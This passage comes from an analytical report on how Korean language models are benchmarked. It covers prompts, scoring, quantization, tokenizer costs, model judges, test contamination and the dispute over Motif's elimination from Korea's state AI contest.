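Lee and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in prompts, generation settings and scoring, but they did not test which of these mattered here. Kakao reports that it put each question in the model's own chat format, gave no solved examples and had the model reason before answering. With this method, some small models scored well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. On KMMLU, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B got 3.07%, Gemma 2 2B got 6.99% and LG's smallest EXAONE 3.5 got 14.27%, while Kakao's own small model got 38.51%. Such low scores suggest that the scoring program found no answer in many of the replies,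 so this comparison is weak evidence about the knowledge of LG's small model.

To remove such differences, Lee and colleagues built HRET, an open-source toolkit that stores the test protocol in a single file, including the prompt, the generation settings and the scoring method. HRET only helps if testers agree to use the same file. When they do, they run the same test, and the team reports reproducing published scores to within 1%. The team also ran three small models on four different machines each, and no score varied by more than 0.3 points. The gaps between LG and Kakao are far larger, but the two companies had chosen different protocols, whereas the machines all ran the same one.

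The software that runs a model may matter more than the hardware. In HRET's tests, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 34% on CLIcK with Hugging Face's software and about 13% with vLLM, a faster program. Lee and colleagues do not explain the drop, and they may also have changed the scoring method between the two runs.

A shared protocol can still favor some models. HRET deducts points for replies that are not in Korean, which its team acknowledges may put multilingual models at a disadvantage.

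### How the scoring rule picks its winners

Likelihood scoring leaves out most closed models and favours those that don't depend on reasoning. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean model, compares only base models and gives each one five solved examples. Among recent multilingual families, it found public base versions only for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The comparison is fair, but it includes none of the closed models a buyer would want to know about.

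Generative scoring can be used on closed models, but it depends on finding the answer in the reply. Lee and colleagues marked EXAONE 3.5 2.4B's replies to HRM8K, a set of Korean maths problems, in three ways. The model scored 2.21% with exact string matching, 14.11% with a program that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, so that 0.5 counts as 1/2, and 17.60% with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o may have accepted some wrong answers, but string matching clearly missed most of the correct ones.

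String matching favours models whose developers trained them to end replies in the expected form. When a vendor designs the test, its own model is the most likely to have had that training. On CLIcK, the three scoring methods agreed to within 1.4 points, but the model scored only 27% to 29%, close to guessing, so this is weak evidence that the choice of method matters little on multiple-choice tests. *Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models* also warns that different scoring methods can support different conclusions, depending on the task.

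### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each?

Hong and colleagues had to choose between these rules for their Korean exams. Their standard prompt was in Korean, but some models did worse with it than with an English one. They gave those models both and reported whichever language had the higher average. For eleven models, that was English. Weighting the two exam sets by their number of questions gives these combined scores:

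| Model | English prompt | Korean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8% | 72.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.6% | 64.5% |
| o4-mini | 72.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, reasoning | not reported | 70.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6% | 36.5% |

The choice of prompt hardly affects o4-mini or Qwen, but it reverses the order of Maverick and EXAONE. Maverick leads by 2.5 points under the team's rule and would trail by 5.6 if every model had received the Korean prompt.

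The case for identical prompts is that they stop testers from favouring a model by putting more work into its prompt. A vendor that tunes the prompt for each model will probably spend far more time on its own model than on its rivals'. Identical prompts also match the way many people will use the models. A Korean school will write its instructions in Korean, and if Llama 4 fails to follow them, that is a real fault in the product.

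On the other hand, giving every model the same prompt favors those trained on similar prompts. The Llama 4 models lost many of their points because they ended replies with an English phrase instead of the expected Korean one, which is unrelated to their knowledge of Korean law. A firm building a product on one of these models would notice this within a day and change the prompt.

The better rule therefore depends on what the score is for. It makes sense to use the prompt that works best for each model when measuring what it knows, but testers who want to find out how models will behave under a customer's own instructions should give every model those instructions. Hong and colleagues' rule is reasonable for an exam. Most of them work at LG, so it counts in their favour that the rule helped LG's foreign rivals most. They also published both sets of scores, so readers can apply the other rule.

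Its weakness is that only some models got a second attempt. Even if the two prompts were equally good, reporting the better score would raise the result by luck. With about 5,400 questions and a score near 70%, that gain should be at most a third of a point, but it grows on smaller tests and with more prompts. A safer method is to fix a few prompts in advance, run every model with all of them on practice questions, and use each model's best prompt for the real test.

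### Reasoning effort

When Hong and colleagues let Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason for longer, both did better on the professional exams overall. A tester can therefore change one model's score just by letting it reason for longer.

Reasoning settings are not directly comparable across vendors. In the new-word test KoAGE, Kim and colleagues ran reasoning models at their lowest setting, which meant low effort for GPT-5 but no reasoning for EXAONE 4.0 and Qwen3. This probably favoured the closed models, though perhaps not by much, because the task mostly requires knowing a word.

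Setting the same length limit for every model can also favor some of them. Kim and colleagues at Yonsei and Datumo reported how many tokens models used on KLEAR, their test of applying Korean rules. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 350 tokens per question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 700, GLM-4.7 about 3,900 and Qwen3.5 about 4,300. A limit of 1,000 tokens would cut off many of the Chinese models' replies but leave most of GPT's intact. Without a limit, models can make up for weaker knowledge by reasoning at length, and the buyer pays for the extra tokens.

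The number of attempts also affects scores. Lee and colleagues found that letting EXAONE 3.5 2.4B answer five times and combining the results multiplied its score on a Korean reasoning test by 2.7.

### Compressed local models

Testers often compress open-weight models to fit their hardware. A model normally stores each weight in 16 bits, so one with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, called quantization, reduces this to about 16 gigabytes. KoAGE used processors with 48 gigabytes of memory, so it ran the two largest EXAONE models in 4 bits and the smaller open-weight models in 16 bits.

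Compression can damage a model more in Korean than in English. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) measured the damage by perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the model's average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. Rounding Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits multiplied its perplexity by 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic.

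*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that compression can leave a model unable to choose some tokens at all. One Qwen model lost 3,827 tokens that stand for pieces of language. Of these, 964 were Korean, the most of any script, and 266 were Latin. Tokens that were rare in training were the most vulnerable.

However, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found that compressing Llama 3.3 70B by a common method hurt other languages no more than English. Model size may explain the difference. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), which tested small models, a compressed Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba on a test where guessing gives 10%, while English scores barely fell.

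Compression therefore favours closed models, which their owners run on suitable hardware, and it is most likely to matter for small models at 3 or 4 bits. Compression probably isn't the main reason EXAONE 4.0 defined only 1.2% of the older words in KoAGE, since EXAONE 4.5 defined 17.8% under the same compression. The compressed score is still more useful to a buyer who plans to run a compressed model, as long as the report labels it.

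### Refusals, filters and hidden instructions

A model may decline a question, or a filter in the vendor's service may block it before the model answers. Suppose a closed model answers 950 of 1,000 questions, gets 760 right and returns nothing for the other 50. It scores 80% if the testers drop the unanswered questions and 76% if they count them as wrong. Dropping them favours cautious models and strict filters, while counting them as wrong treats a refusal, such as declining to discuss a drug dose, as a lack of knowledge. KoAGE counted both "don't know" replies and empty ones as wrong, which is harsh on a model that admits ignorance but treats all models alike. Reporting the number of missing answers separately would let readers choose between the two scoring methods.

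Vendors also add system prompts, which are instructions that the user doesn't see, to their chatbots. The KoAGE team sent its questions through APIs without a system prompt, so someone who types the same question into a vendor's chatbot may get a different answer. The chatbot may also run another version of the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes checking whether a provider discloses which API version its chatbot uses and whether its change log covers the chatbot. Without that information, a score from the API is only rough evidence about the chatbot.

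### Models that change or disappear

A closed model can change under the same name, while an open-weight model stays the same as long as someone keeps the file. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May 2026. When the researchers repeated it in June with the same version and settings, the effect was absent in all eight runs. They conclude that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it, but this is a single case, and they inferred the change rather than observing it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which tracked GPT models for 18 months, also found that one model's prediction error jumped within a day when OpenAI changed the service behind it.

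Retirement is more common and makes it impossible to repeat a test. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that Anthropic had retired every Claude 3 model by April 2026 and that OpenAI scheduled o1, o4-mini, GPT-4 and three others for shutdown on 23 October. These models include the two that scored highest on the Korean professional exams, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody can rerun the test to check their scores, but anyone with enough processors can still rerun it on EXAONE 4.0.

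Saved replies are the best protection against losing access to a model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of its fifteen models were no longer available when the study was revisited two to three months later. The saved raw outputs still made it possible to recheck most of the analysis. According to the paper, half of it would have been impossible to test with only the summary tables.

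### The same text at a different price

Vendors charge by the token, and the same text can take more tokens in one language than in another. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measures this as a premium:

$$P = \frac{\text{tokens for a text in the local language}}{\text{tokens for the same text in English}}$$

A premium of 2 doubles the cost of processing a text and halves how much of it fits into the model's context, the most text the model can process at once. The premium tends to be highest for languages that were rare in the text the developer used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary.

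| Tokenizer | Text | Premium | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o200k_base | Simplified Chinese | 1.25 | *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* |
| OpenAI's o200k_base | Chinese, Japanese and Korean together | 1.44 | *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* |
| OpenAI's o200k_base | South Asian languages | 2.13 | *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* |
| GPT-4o's | Bengali | 1.56 | *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* |
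| Qwen2.5's and Mistral's | Bengali | about 4.5 | *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* |
| Mistral's and Nvidia's | Khmer | about 13 | *M-GATE* |

The figures come from *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) and *M-GATE* (2026), which used different texts, so small differences between the figures mean little. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both use OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer. The two open-weight tokenizers need more tokens for Bengali than GPT-4o's does, so a school running Qwen2.5 on its own computer would save the API fee but need nearly three times as many tokens.

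A premium can also mislead, because it compares a tokenizer's token count in one language only with its own count in English. *M-GATE* reports that the tokenizer of Claude 4.7 and 4.8 fits only 3.1 characters of English into a token, against 4.2 to 4.8 for most others. If a document has 9,000 characters in English, a tokenizer with 3.1 characters per token and a premium of 1.5 needs about 4,350 tokens for the local-language version. A tokenizer with 4.5 characters per token needs only 3,600, even with a higher premium of 1.8.

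Counting tokens on the same local text avoids this problem. In KLEAR's Korean figures, the same 861 requests took 0.4 million input tokens with Qwen3.5, 0.5 million with GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.6 million with GLM-4.7 and 0.8 million with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude needed about twice as many tokens as Qwen, though because the figures are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4. Outsiders can't examine why, because Anthropic, like Google, offers a token-counting service but doesn't publish its tokenizer (*The African Language Tax*, 2026).

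Domestic developers can gain an advantage through tokenization. Naver replaced the Korean rules in an OpenAI tokenizer and cut the tokens needed for general Korean text by about 27%. Fewer tokens also let a model that reasons in Korean fit more reasoning within a test's token limit.

The tokenizer often has little effect on the final bill, though. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared list prices in November and found that the same English text cost 16 times as much with GPT-4o as with the Indian model Sarvam 105B, a larger difference than any language premium it measured. Long reasoning can also affect the bill more than the tokenizer does. On KLEAR, Qwen3.5 used the fewest input tokens but generated about nine output tokens for each one. A buyer should compare the cost of a finished task, such as one summarised contract, rather than the price per token.

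### How far to trust a model judge

A task such as writing a letter to a customer has no single correct answer, so testers often use a language model as the judge. In the two common designs, the judge reads the request and either scores one reply, usually against a list of criteria or a reference answer, or picks the better of two. Judges tend to favour a reply for its position or its length. Careful testers show each pair in both orders to offset the position bias.

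Most researchers check how good their judge is, but not always in every language they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used model judges outside English or across languages. GPT models served as judges in 26 of them, and 15 relied on a single model family. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with human or other reference answers in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English, where the check was needed least. One of the studies it covers tested judges in 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

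$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Korean results are better, at least for a narrow task. In KoAGE, judges marked definitions of new words as exact, partly right or wrong. A Korean-language expert agreed with the judges on 81.3% of a sample of 150. Agreement by chance would be about 33%, so kappa is $(0.813 - 0.33)/(1 - 0.33) \approx 0.72$. Agreement was 91% when the tested model had seen only the word and 72% when it had also seen the word in a sentence, perhaps because more of those definitions were nearly right.

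Some judges also seem to work about equally well in many languages. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 22 models choose the better of two answers about an image in 25 languages. GPT-5 was right in 81.7% of cases in English, 81.1% in Korean and 80.6% in Kazakh. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 40.8%, worse than chance. It scored only 40.2% in English, so language wasn't the cause, although the team describes the result as a collapse across languages. Replies that the scoring program could not read counted as wrong, which may partly explain the low scores.

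This test doesn't show that GPT-5 can judge the quality of Korean writing. Gemini 3 Pro translated all the answers from English, and the better answer was usually the one that described the image correctly. So a judge could do well without noticing that a reply uses the wrong level of politeness, which is the kind of mistake a domestic model might avoid.

#### Judging one's own family

A judge may also prefer replies from its own developer's models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested this in seven languages, not including Korean. For each pair of judge and related model, it measured how much more often the judge preferred the model's replies than human raters did, then subtracted the same figure for six other judges. The result was positive for most pairs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that mark answers about images and found a preference in nine of twelve pairings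 within the Qwen family, though chance would produce at least nine about 7% of the time.

Subtracting the other judges' figures is important because a raw preference mixes bias with quality, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out. If GPT models write the best replies, even a fair GPT judge will prefer them. The paper also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves. If so, a GPT judge could favour a Korean model trained on GPT's outputs over a more independent one.

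When a tested model also acts as the judge, the usual remedy is to use a judge from another vendor. In one KoAGE task, four copies of a model chat in a simulated online community, and a judge decides whether at least two of them ended up with the same new word. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the tested models, made the original decisions. Claude Opus 5 then judged all 497 sessions again and agreed in 96.8% of them. Agreement fell to 85.7% when the judges had to choose among five descriptions of how the new word related to the one people had actually coined. The choice of judge therefore hardly affects the yes-or-no results but has some effect on the five-way ones.

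Using different judges for different models makes their scores harder to compare. For the definitions, a GPT judge marked the Claude models, to keep Claude from marking its own family, and Claude Opus 5 marked all the others. On a sample of 300 answers, such a pair of judges agreed only about 80% of the time. Having both judges mark every answer would cost more but would separate differences between the models from differences between the judges. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) adds that testers need to check the judge's prompt as well as the judge, separately for each language.

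### Letting users vote

In human-vote arenas, two unnamed models answer the same request, and users choose between the replies instead of a model judge. A Korean voter will notice stilted wording that a model judge might miss.

How to interpret the resulting ranking depends on who votes and in which language. The best-known site, Arena, draws users from all over the world, so its overall ranking is a poor guide to performance in any one language. The Korean site whose votes Son and colleagues compared with KMMLU is closer to what a Korean buyer needs, but it supplied only 3,253 votes. If those votes covered 20 models, there would be about 17 per pair. KoBALT recruited its own annotators instead, which gives more control over who votes, but the requests come from the researchers rather than from users.

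Japan's blind trial of domestic models for Gennai may combine the strengths of both, since the voters are officials who write Japanese as part of their job. An official can tell whether a letter is polite but probably won't look up every regulation it cites, so votes can't replace an exam when factual errors matter.

### What a report has to disclose

Someone who wants to repeat a comparison, or at least check it after the models are gone, needs the following:

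- the exact version of every model and the date of each run, and for open-weight models the number of bits per weight and the software that ran them
- the full prompts, including any system prompt and solved examples, and how many other prompts the testers tried for each model
- the reasoning setting, the limit on output length, the degree of randomness and the number of attempts
- the scoring code, and the number of refusals, blocked questions and unreadable replies for each model
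- the judge's version and prompt, and how often it agreed with human raters in the language tested
- the token counts and the cost per task
- every raw reply

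## Leaked questions and training for the test

Even a report with all these details can't show whether the test questions were in a model's training data. For example, a developer's crawler might copy a Korean website where people post old exam papers, some of which are in KMMLU. Through this accidental contamination, the model would be trained on test questions, possibly with the answers.

A developer might train on old pharmacy exams because it wants a model that knows pharmacy law. That is legitimate, and human candidates prepare in the same way. A developer that trains for the test is instead trying to raise its score. It finds out which tasks in a well-known benchmark its model fails, then buys or writes data to fix those failures. The press calls this "benchmaxxing", and it can raise scores even if the model never sees a test question.

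### KMMLU's own training set

Son and colleagues released KMMLU with a training set of 208,522 other exam questions, which makes it hard to say where legitimate preparation ends. Using a published training set isn't cheating, but it trains a model on the test's topics, wording and answer format, much as fine-tuning did for KLUE. A foreign model in the same table may have had no such training.

It is reasonable to judge training on old exams by whether the gain carries over to new questions. If the model also scores higher on next year's exam, it has learned something about the subject, whereas a gain on KMMLU alone means it has only learned to do better on that benchmark. Developers can check this themselves, and readers could judge a KMMLU score much better if developers also reported whether they had used the training set and how the model scored on a recent exam.

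Even a developer who follows the rules can contaminate its model by using this training set. In an audit of KMMLU, Hong and colleagues compared questions by their longest shared sequence of text and found a 5.46% overlap between the training and test sets. If that is a share of the test, about 1,900 test questions also appear in the training set. The overlap occurs because KMMLU draws on hundreds of Korean exams, and related exams share questions. For the same reason, 5.36% of the test is duplicated within the test itself. Those duplicates don't leak answers, but they mean the same knowledge is counted more than once.

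### How much leakage could change a score

Some of the 7.66% of questions that the audit found faulty, about 2,700 in all, have "leaked answers", meaning that the question's own text gives the answer away. Hong and colleagues found that models scored higher on these than on sound questions, so they inflate scores. The other faults, such as unclear wording and wrong notation, lowered scores. Contamination is a different problem and a greater threat to a ranking, because it helps only the models that trained on the test questions, while a giveaway in the text helps any model that can read Korean.

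To look for it, the team compared KMMLU with the Korean part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text that developers use for pretraining. It flagged 1.88% of the questions, or about 660 if the team checked only the test set. If a share $c$ of the questions has leaked and a model would otherwise score $s$, remembering every leaked answer raises its score by

$$\Delta = c\,(1 - s)$$

For a model that would score 60% without leakage, the FineWeb2 matches could add at most 0.0188 × 0.40, or about 0.8 points. The overlap with the training set could add up to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of Kanana 32.5B and Qwen2.5 32B, which were one point apart on KMMLU, but not to explain GPT-4's 6.6-point lead over HyperCLOVA X. These figures cover only close copies in two known sources, so total leakage could be larger.

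Son and colleagues had tested for leakage in another way and found that the models of early 2024 could not reproduce the questions word for word. This is compatible with the audit's finding that copies of some questions were available to developers, because a model can reproduce a learned answer without being able to reproduce the question's wording. Anyone can download the test, and there have been two more years in which it could have entered the training data of newer models.

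### Why leakage may be uneven

If every model had been trained on the same leaked questions, scores would be too high, but the ranking might still be roughly right. There are reasons to expect uneven leakage, though they differ on which models it would help.

Domestic developers probably crawl local websites more thoroughly. The KMMLU questions came from a Korean site where people upload exam papers. A company that builds its own crawl of the Korean web, as SK Telecom did, is more likely to have copied such a site in full than one that treats Korean as one of a hundred languages. Some of a domestic model's home-language advantage on native exams could therefore come from leaked questions. The same text may also have taught the model a good deal of Korean law, and the score doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

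Closed vendors disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't rule out that it includes pages containing the test questions. Vendors also receive the questions whenever someone tests a model through the API. The requests normally don't include the answer key, and vendors often promise business customers not to train on their data, but outsiders can't verify that they keep this promise. Testers can keep questions private by running open-weight models on their own machines, but a test is no longer fully private once they use it on a closed model.

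### What each check can detect

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. N-gram matching splits a test question into such runs and searches for them in the training text. It works well on exact copies but can fail after a tiny change. The quality-control question quoted earlier has seven words in Korean:

> 전수검사가 불가능하여 반드시 샘플링검사를 하여야 하는 경우는?

A search for leaked questions that matches runs of five words can miss a Korean question after a small change. A seven-word question contains three such runs. If a website writes 해야, the contracted form of 하여야, near the middle of the question, all three runs change and the search finds nothing. Korean attaches particles and endings to its words, so even a light rewrite can break many runs, and a translation breaks all of them.

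Searching for leaked questions also requires the training text, which few developers publish. A match in FineWeb2 shows that a question was on the public web, but it doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it or that the answer was on the web too.

In a recitation test, which requires access only to the model, the tester enters the first half of a question and checks whether the model completes the rest word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence of contamination, because a model is very unlikely to guess the exact wording of four answer options. A failed test is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the question, partly because vendors can train models not to repeat long texts.

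Fresh exams avoid the need to search for copies, since a model can't have seen a paper written after its training data ended. They can also show how much older leaks helped. Suppose model A's data ended between an old exam and a new one, and model B's data ended before both. If the new exam is harder, both models should drop. The extra drop for A is

$$L = (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

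If A falls from 78% to 70% and B from 66% to 63%, $L$ is 5 points. Some of this may reflect knowledge a buyer would want rather than leakage, since A's training data may also have included the laws in force at the time of the old exam.

KMMLU-Pro, the professional licence test, uses this approach, and Hong and colleagues found no matches for it in FineWeb2 or KMMLU's training questions. However, its questions from the doctors', dentists', pharmacists' and lawyers' exams, 823 of the 2,822 (29%), come from two datasets that other researchers introduced in 2024. Unless those datasets had been updated with newer exams, developers could have had these questions well before KMMLU-Pro appeared.

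None of these checks is designed to detect training for the test. A developer can train a model on thousands of new tasks written in the style of a benchmark, and a search for copied questions will find nothing. Korea's state contest ran into this problem in August 2026.

### How Motif came first and went out

After eliminating Naver Cloud over originality in the first round, the ministry admitted one more team, Motif Technologies, through a separate selection. The company's Motif 3 later led the Korean models on the Artificial Analysis index with 47 points, but the ministry eliminated the team on 18 August.

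The second round divided its 100 points in the same way as the first. Seo (서, 2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, describes what each part covered:

- **Benchmarks, 40 points.** The Artificial Analysis index counted for 25. A private test from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, counted for 15 and covered maths, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions.
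- **Experts, 35 points.** Ten outsiders from industry, universities and research institutes judged each team's technology, results and likely contribution to the economy. They also checked that the model met the minimum standard of originality.
- **Users, 25 points.** The heads of 49 AI start-ups awarded up to 15 points and 185 members of the public up to 10. The ministry had chosen the public panel at random, with quotas for age and sex.

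At first the ministry published only the top score and the average in each part. It released the full results on 27 August, as Choi, Ahn and Seo (최, 안, 서, 2026) report in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*:

| Part | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Users | 25 | 19.1 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 14.1 |
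| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif received 4.0 more points than LG on the benchmarks, but 2.4 fewer from the experts and 4.8 fewer from the users. It came first on the index but narrowly last on NIA's test, where it scored 12.7 out of 15 and SK Telecom scored 13.4.

#### A 16-point lead that became four

Motif objected that the ministry had reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. The published figures are consistent with the ministry dividing each index score by four. Yoo (유, 2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, gives Motif's index score as 47.4, and a quarter of that rounds to 11.9, the score Motif received. SK Telecom's 35 became 8.8.

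Seung-hyun Lee, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the smaller gap in a column for the news site ZDNet Korea. He argued that nobody knows exactly what a difference in index points means, so shrinking it was a sensible correction. But the formula only applied the index's 25% weight, with no adjustment for uncertainty. No Korean model reached 50 out of 100 on the index, so each received less than half of the 25 available points.

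Another common formula gives the best model full marks and scales the others in proportion. Motif would then have received 25 points for the index and LG about 16.5. With everything else unchanged, Motif would have had 78.9 points in total and LG 77.7, and the ministry would have eliminated LG. If the ministry had scaled every part of the contest this way, LG would again have finished ahead of Motif, by less than a point. The result depended heavily on the formula, but that doesn't show that the ministry treated Motif unfairly. According to Choi, Ahn and Seo, the ministry said it had worked out the criteria with the teams in several meetings and that no team objected to the final version.

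### Did Motif train for the test?

The suspicion began with AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas and sells data to improve them. Seo (서, 2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, reports that AfterQuery approached the contest teams around a machine learning conference in Korea in July and told them that its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks. It later wrote on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3. Seo reported on 27 August that AfterQuery also pointed to the model's results on several benchmarks in that post. Two of them, which test the use of banking tools and work in a computer terminal, are among the nine in the current index.

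Motif admitted buying data but denied using it to train specifically for the index. Its chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, told Seo that a useful assistant needs training data for many kinds of task, and that scores rise because the model gets better at those tasks. Hyun-ah Kim (2026), in *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation*, also reports Motif's argument that it did well in areas where it hadn't needed the data. Motif 3 led the Korean models in six of the nine tests. According to Kim, SK Telecom and LG had not bought data related to the index. LG did face an unproven online claim that it had tuned K-EXAONE for a Korean test set.

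According to Lee, tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) make up 34% of the index. For better agent scores alone to explain Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage, AfterQuery's data would have had to raise Motif's average on those tests by about 29 points (10/0.34). A gain of that size is possible, and the data may have helped with coding too, but a few extra points on one test would not have been enough to explain the lead.

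At its briefing on 18 August, the ministry said that Artificial Analysis had found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting (learning the test's examples so closely that the skill doesn't carry over to other questions). Critics replied that Artificial Analysis sees only the answers a model returns through its API and can't tell how the developer trained it.

Artificial Analysis's finding counts against the claim that Motif 3 had memorised questions, but the more plausible accusation was that Motif had bought practice tasks similar to the test. The critics are right that outputs cannot rule this out, because a model trained on similar tasks would have no memorised test questions to repeat. There is also no clear point at which such practice becomes improper, since tasks that resemble real banking work will also resemble a good test of it.

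Motif's poor results with users don't settle whether it trained for the test either, since a model can be unpleasant to use without such training. Kim reports that in July a test version of Motif 3 garbled a line of the Korean national anthem. An index of English tests can't detect that kind of weakness in Korean. But a test version of Upstage's Solar Open 2 invented a fourth verse, and Upstage still went through to the next round.

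The most informative evidence would be Motif 3's scores with and without AfterQuery's data, both on the index and on similar tests that the data did not target. A gain on both would support Lim's account, and a gain on the index alone would support his critics. ZDNet Korea reported on 27 August that unnamed people at rival companies had asked Motif to publish its scores from before and after it used the data. They noted that Motif was demanding openness from the ministry at the same time.

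### The objection and the third round

Motif at first accepted its elimination. In the objection it made public on 27 August, it said it wanted transparency and was not trying to return to the contest. Gyu-lee Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif asked for the detailed scores, the experts' criteria and information on whether users had known which company's model they were judging.

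The ministry has told users which model they are testing since the first round because, it says, they can work this out from the replies. A determined user can, by asking the model who made it. But members of the public who don't go looking for the name would still judge with less bias if the test hid it, and Japan is using blind comparisons for its own government assistant. With 25 points at stake, even imperfect blinding seems worthwhile, particularly when a start-up is competing with LG and SK Telecom.

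The ministry published the full scores the same evening, after the other teams had agreed. Motif then questioned how the experts had marked and who they were. A person at a rival company replied that naming the experts would keep them from judging again, and that the country had few to choose from. The state agency handling the objection dismissed it on 10 September. According to ZDNet Korea, the agency's letter reportedly gave no reasons, and the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately. Motif had already said that it would not take part in the third round whatever the outcome.

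SK Telecom, Upstage and LG remain, and the ministry plans to choose two final teams in early 2027. In August it said it would discuss changes to the criteria with the three teams, some of which want benchmarks to count for less. A person at one of the companies warned in ZDNet Korea that this would give more weight to the expert score, although nobody outside the ministry knows how the experts arrive at it. The results support that concern, because the four expert scores were within 2.4 points of one another and no team can tell from a score of 29.1 or 29.5 what to improve.

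Experts quoted by Seo (서, 2026) in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* made more specific proposals. Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University wanted several outside benchmarks for different skills, since a good model should do well on any of them. Seung-hyun Lee would use a foreign index only as a pass mark or give it 20% to 30% of the total, a range that includes the 25% it already had. He would also replace users' impressions with measurements such as response time, cost and success in using tools. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean information company, asked the ministry to record exactly which model version and software each panel had used, so that others could repeat the test.

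Korea's parliamentary research service would go further and judge the models by how many people and companies use them, but ZDNet Korea points out that hardly any reliable usage data exists. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has himself asked whether rules written a year and a half earlier still suit a field that changes every few months.

### What each remedy costs

A private test prevents developers from training on its exact questions. *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) kept the five tests in the first version of its Korean ranking private and compared them with three popular Korean training datasets. Less than 1% of each test overlapped with any of the datasets. But four of the tests were translations of public English ones, so a model could have learned the answers in English, and a search of Korean text would not reveal it. Developers could also submit many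 versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score, which gradually fits the model to the test even if they never see the questions.

The main drawback of keeping test questions private is that outsiders can't check them. Hong and colleagues could count KMMLU's faulty questions only because the test was public. If 7% of NIA's questions were faulty, the teams would have no way to find out. They also have to trust whoever runs the test, and Upstage, the company behind the Korean ranking, makes models itself. Good private questions are also expensive. Park and colleagues paid $80,000 to have people review the translations of three tests and left a fourth unreviewed because reviewing it would have cost $720,000.

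Yearly exams are cheaper, since the state writes the questions anyway, and anyone can inspect them afterwards. But the questions in each exam are new to models only until developers add them to their training data, and a score from 2026 isn't directly comparable with one from 2027. To compare models across years, testers would have to run older models again on each new exam, which is impossible once a vendor has retired them. Many languages, including most of those spoken in Ghana, have no such exams.

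Using several outside tests reduces the incentive to train for any one of them but doesn't remove it, since the Artificial Analysis index already combined nine. According to Lee, Artificial Analysis plans to change its tests and weights regularly to keep developers from targeting them, whereas the ministry announced a fixed allocation of points in advance. Changing the tests without notice would make preparation harder, but the teams could fairly complain that they didn't know the rules.

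A delayed release would keep most of the benefit of a private test while sacrificing less openness. NIA could keep its questions secret during a round, then publish them with every model's replies and write new ones for the next. Before the round, it could publish a hash of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so outsiders could later confirm that it had released the questions it used. It would have to pay for new questions each time, but researchers could check the old ones for faults, as Hong and colleagues did with KMMLU.

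## Choosing tests and rivals, and telling a lead from chance

A vendor can mislead readers by choosing which tests and rivals to include, even if the questions never leaked, every model got the same prompt and every score is reported correctly. Readers can also mistake a lead for a real difference when another set of questions could easily have reversed it.

### The highest Korean average

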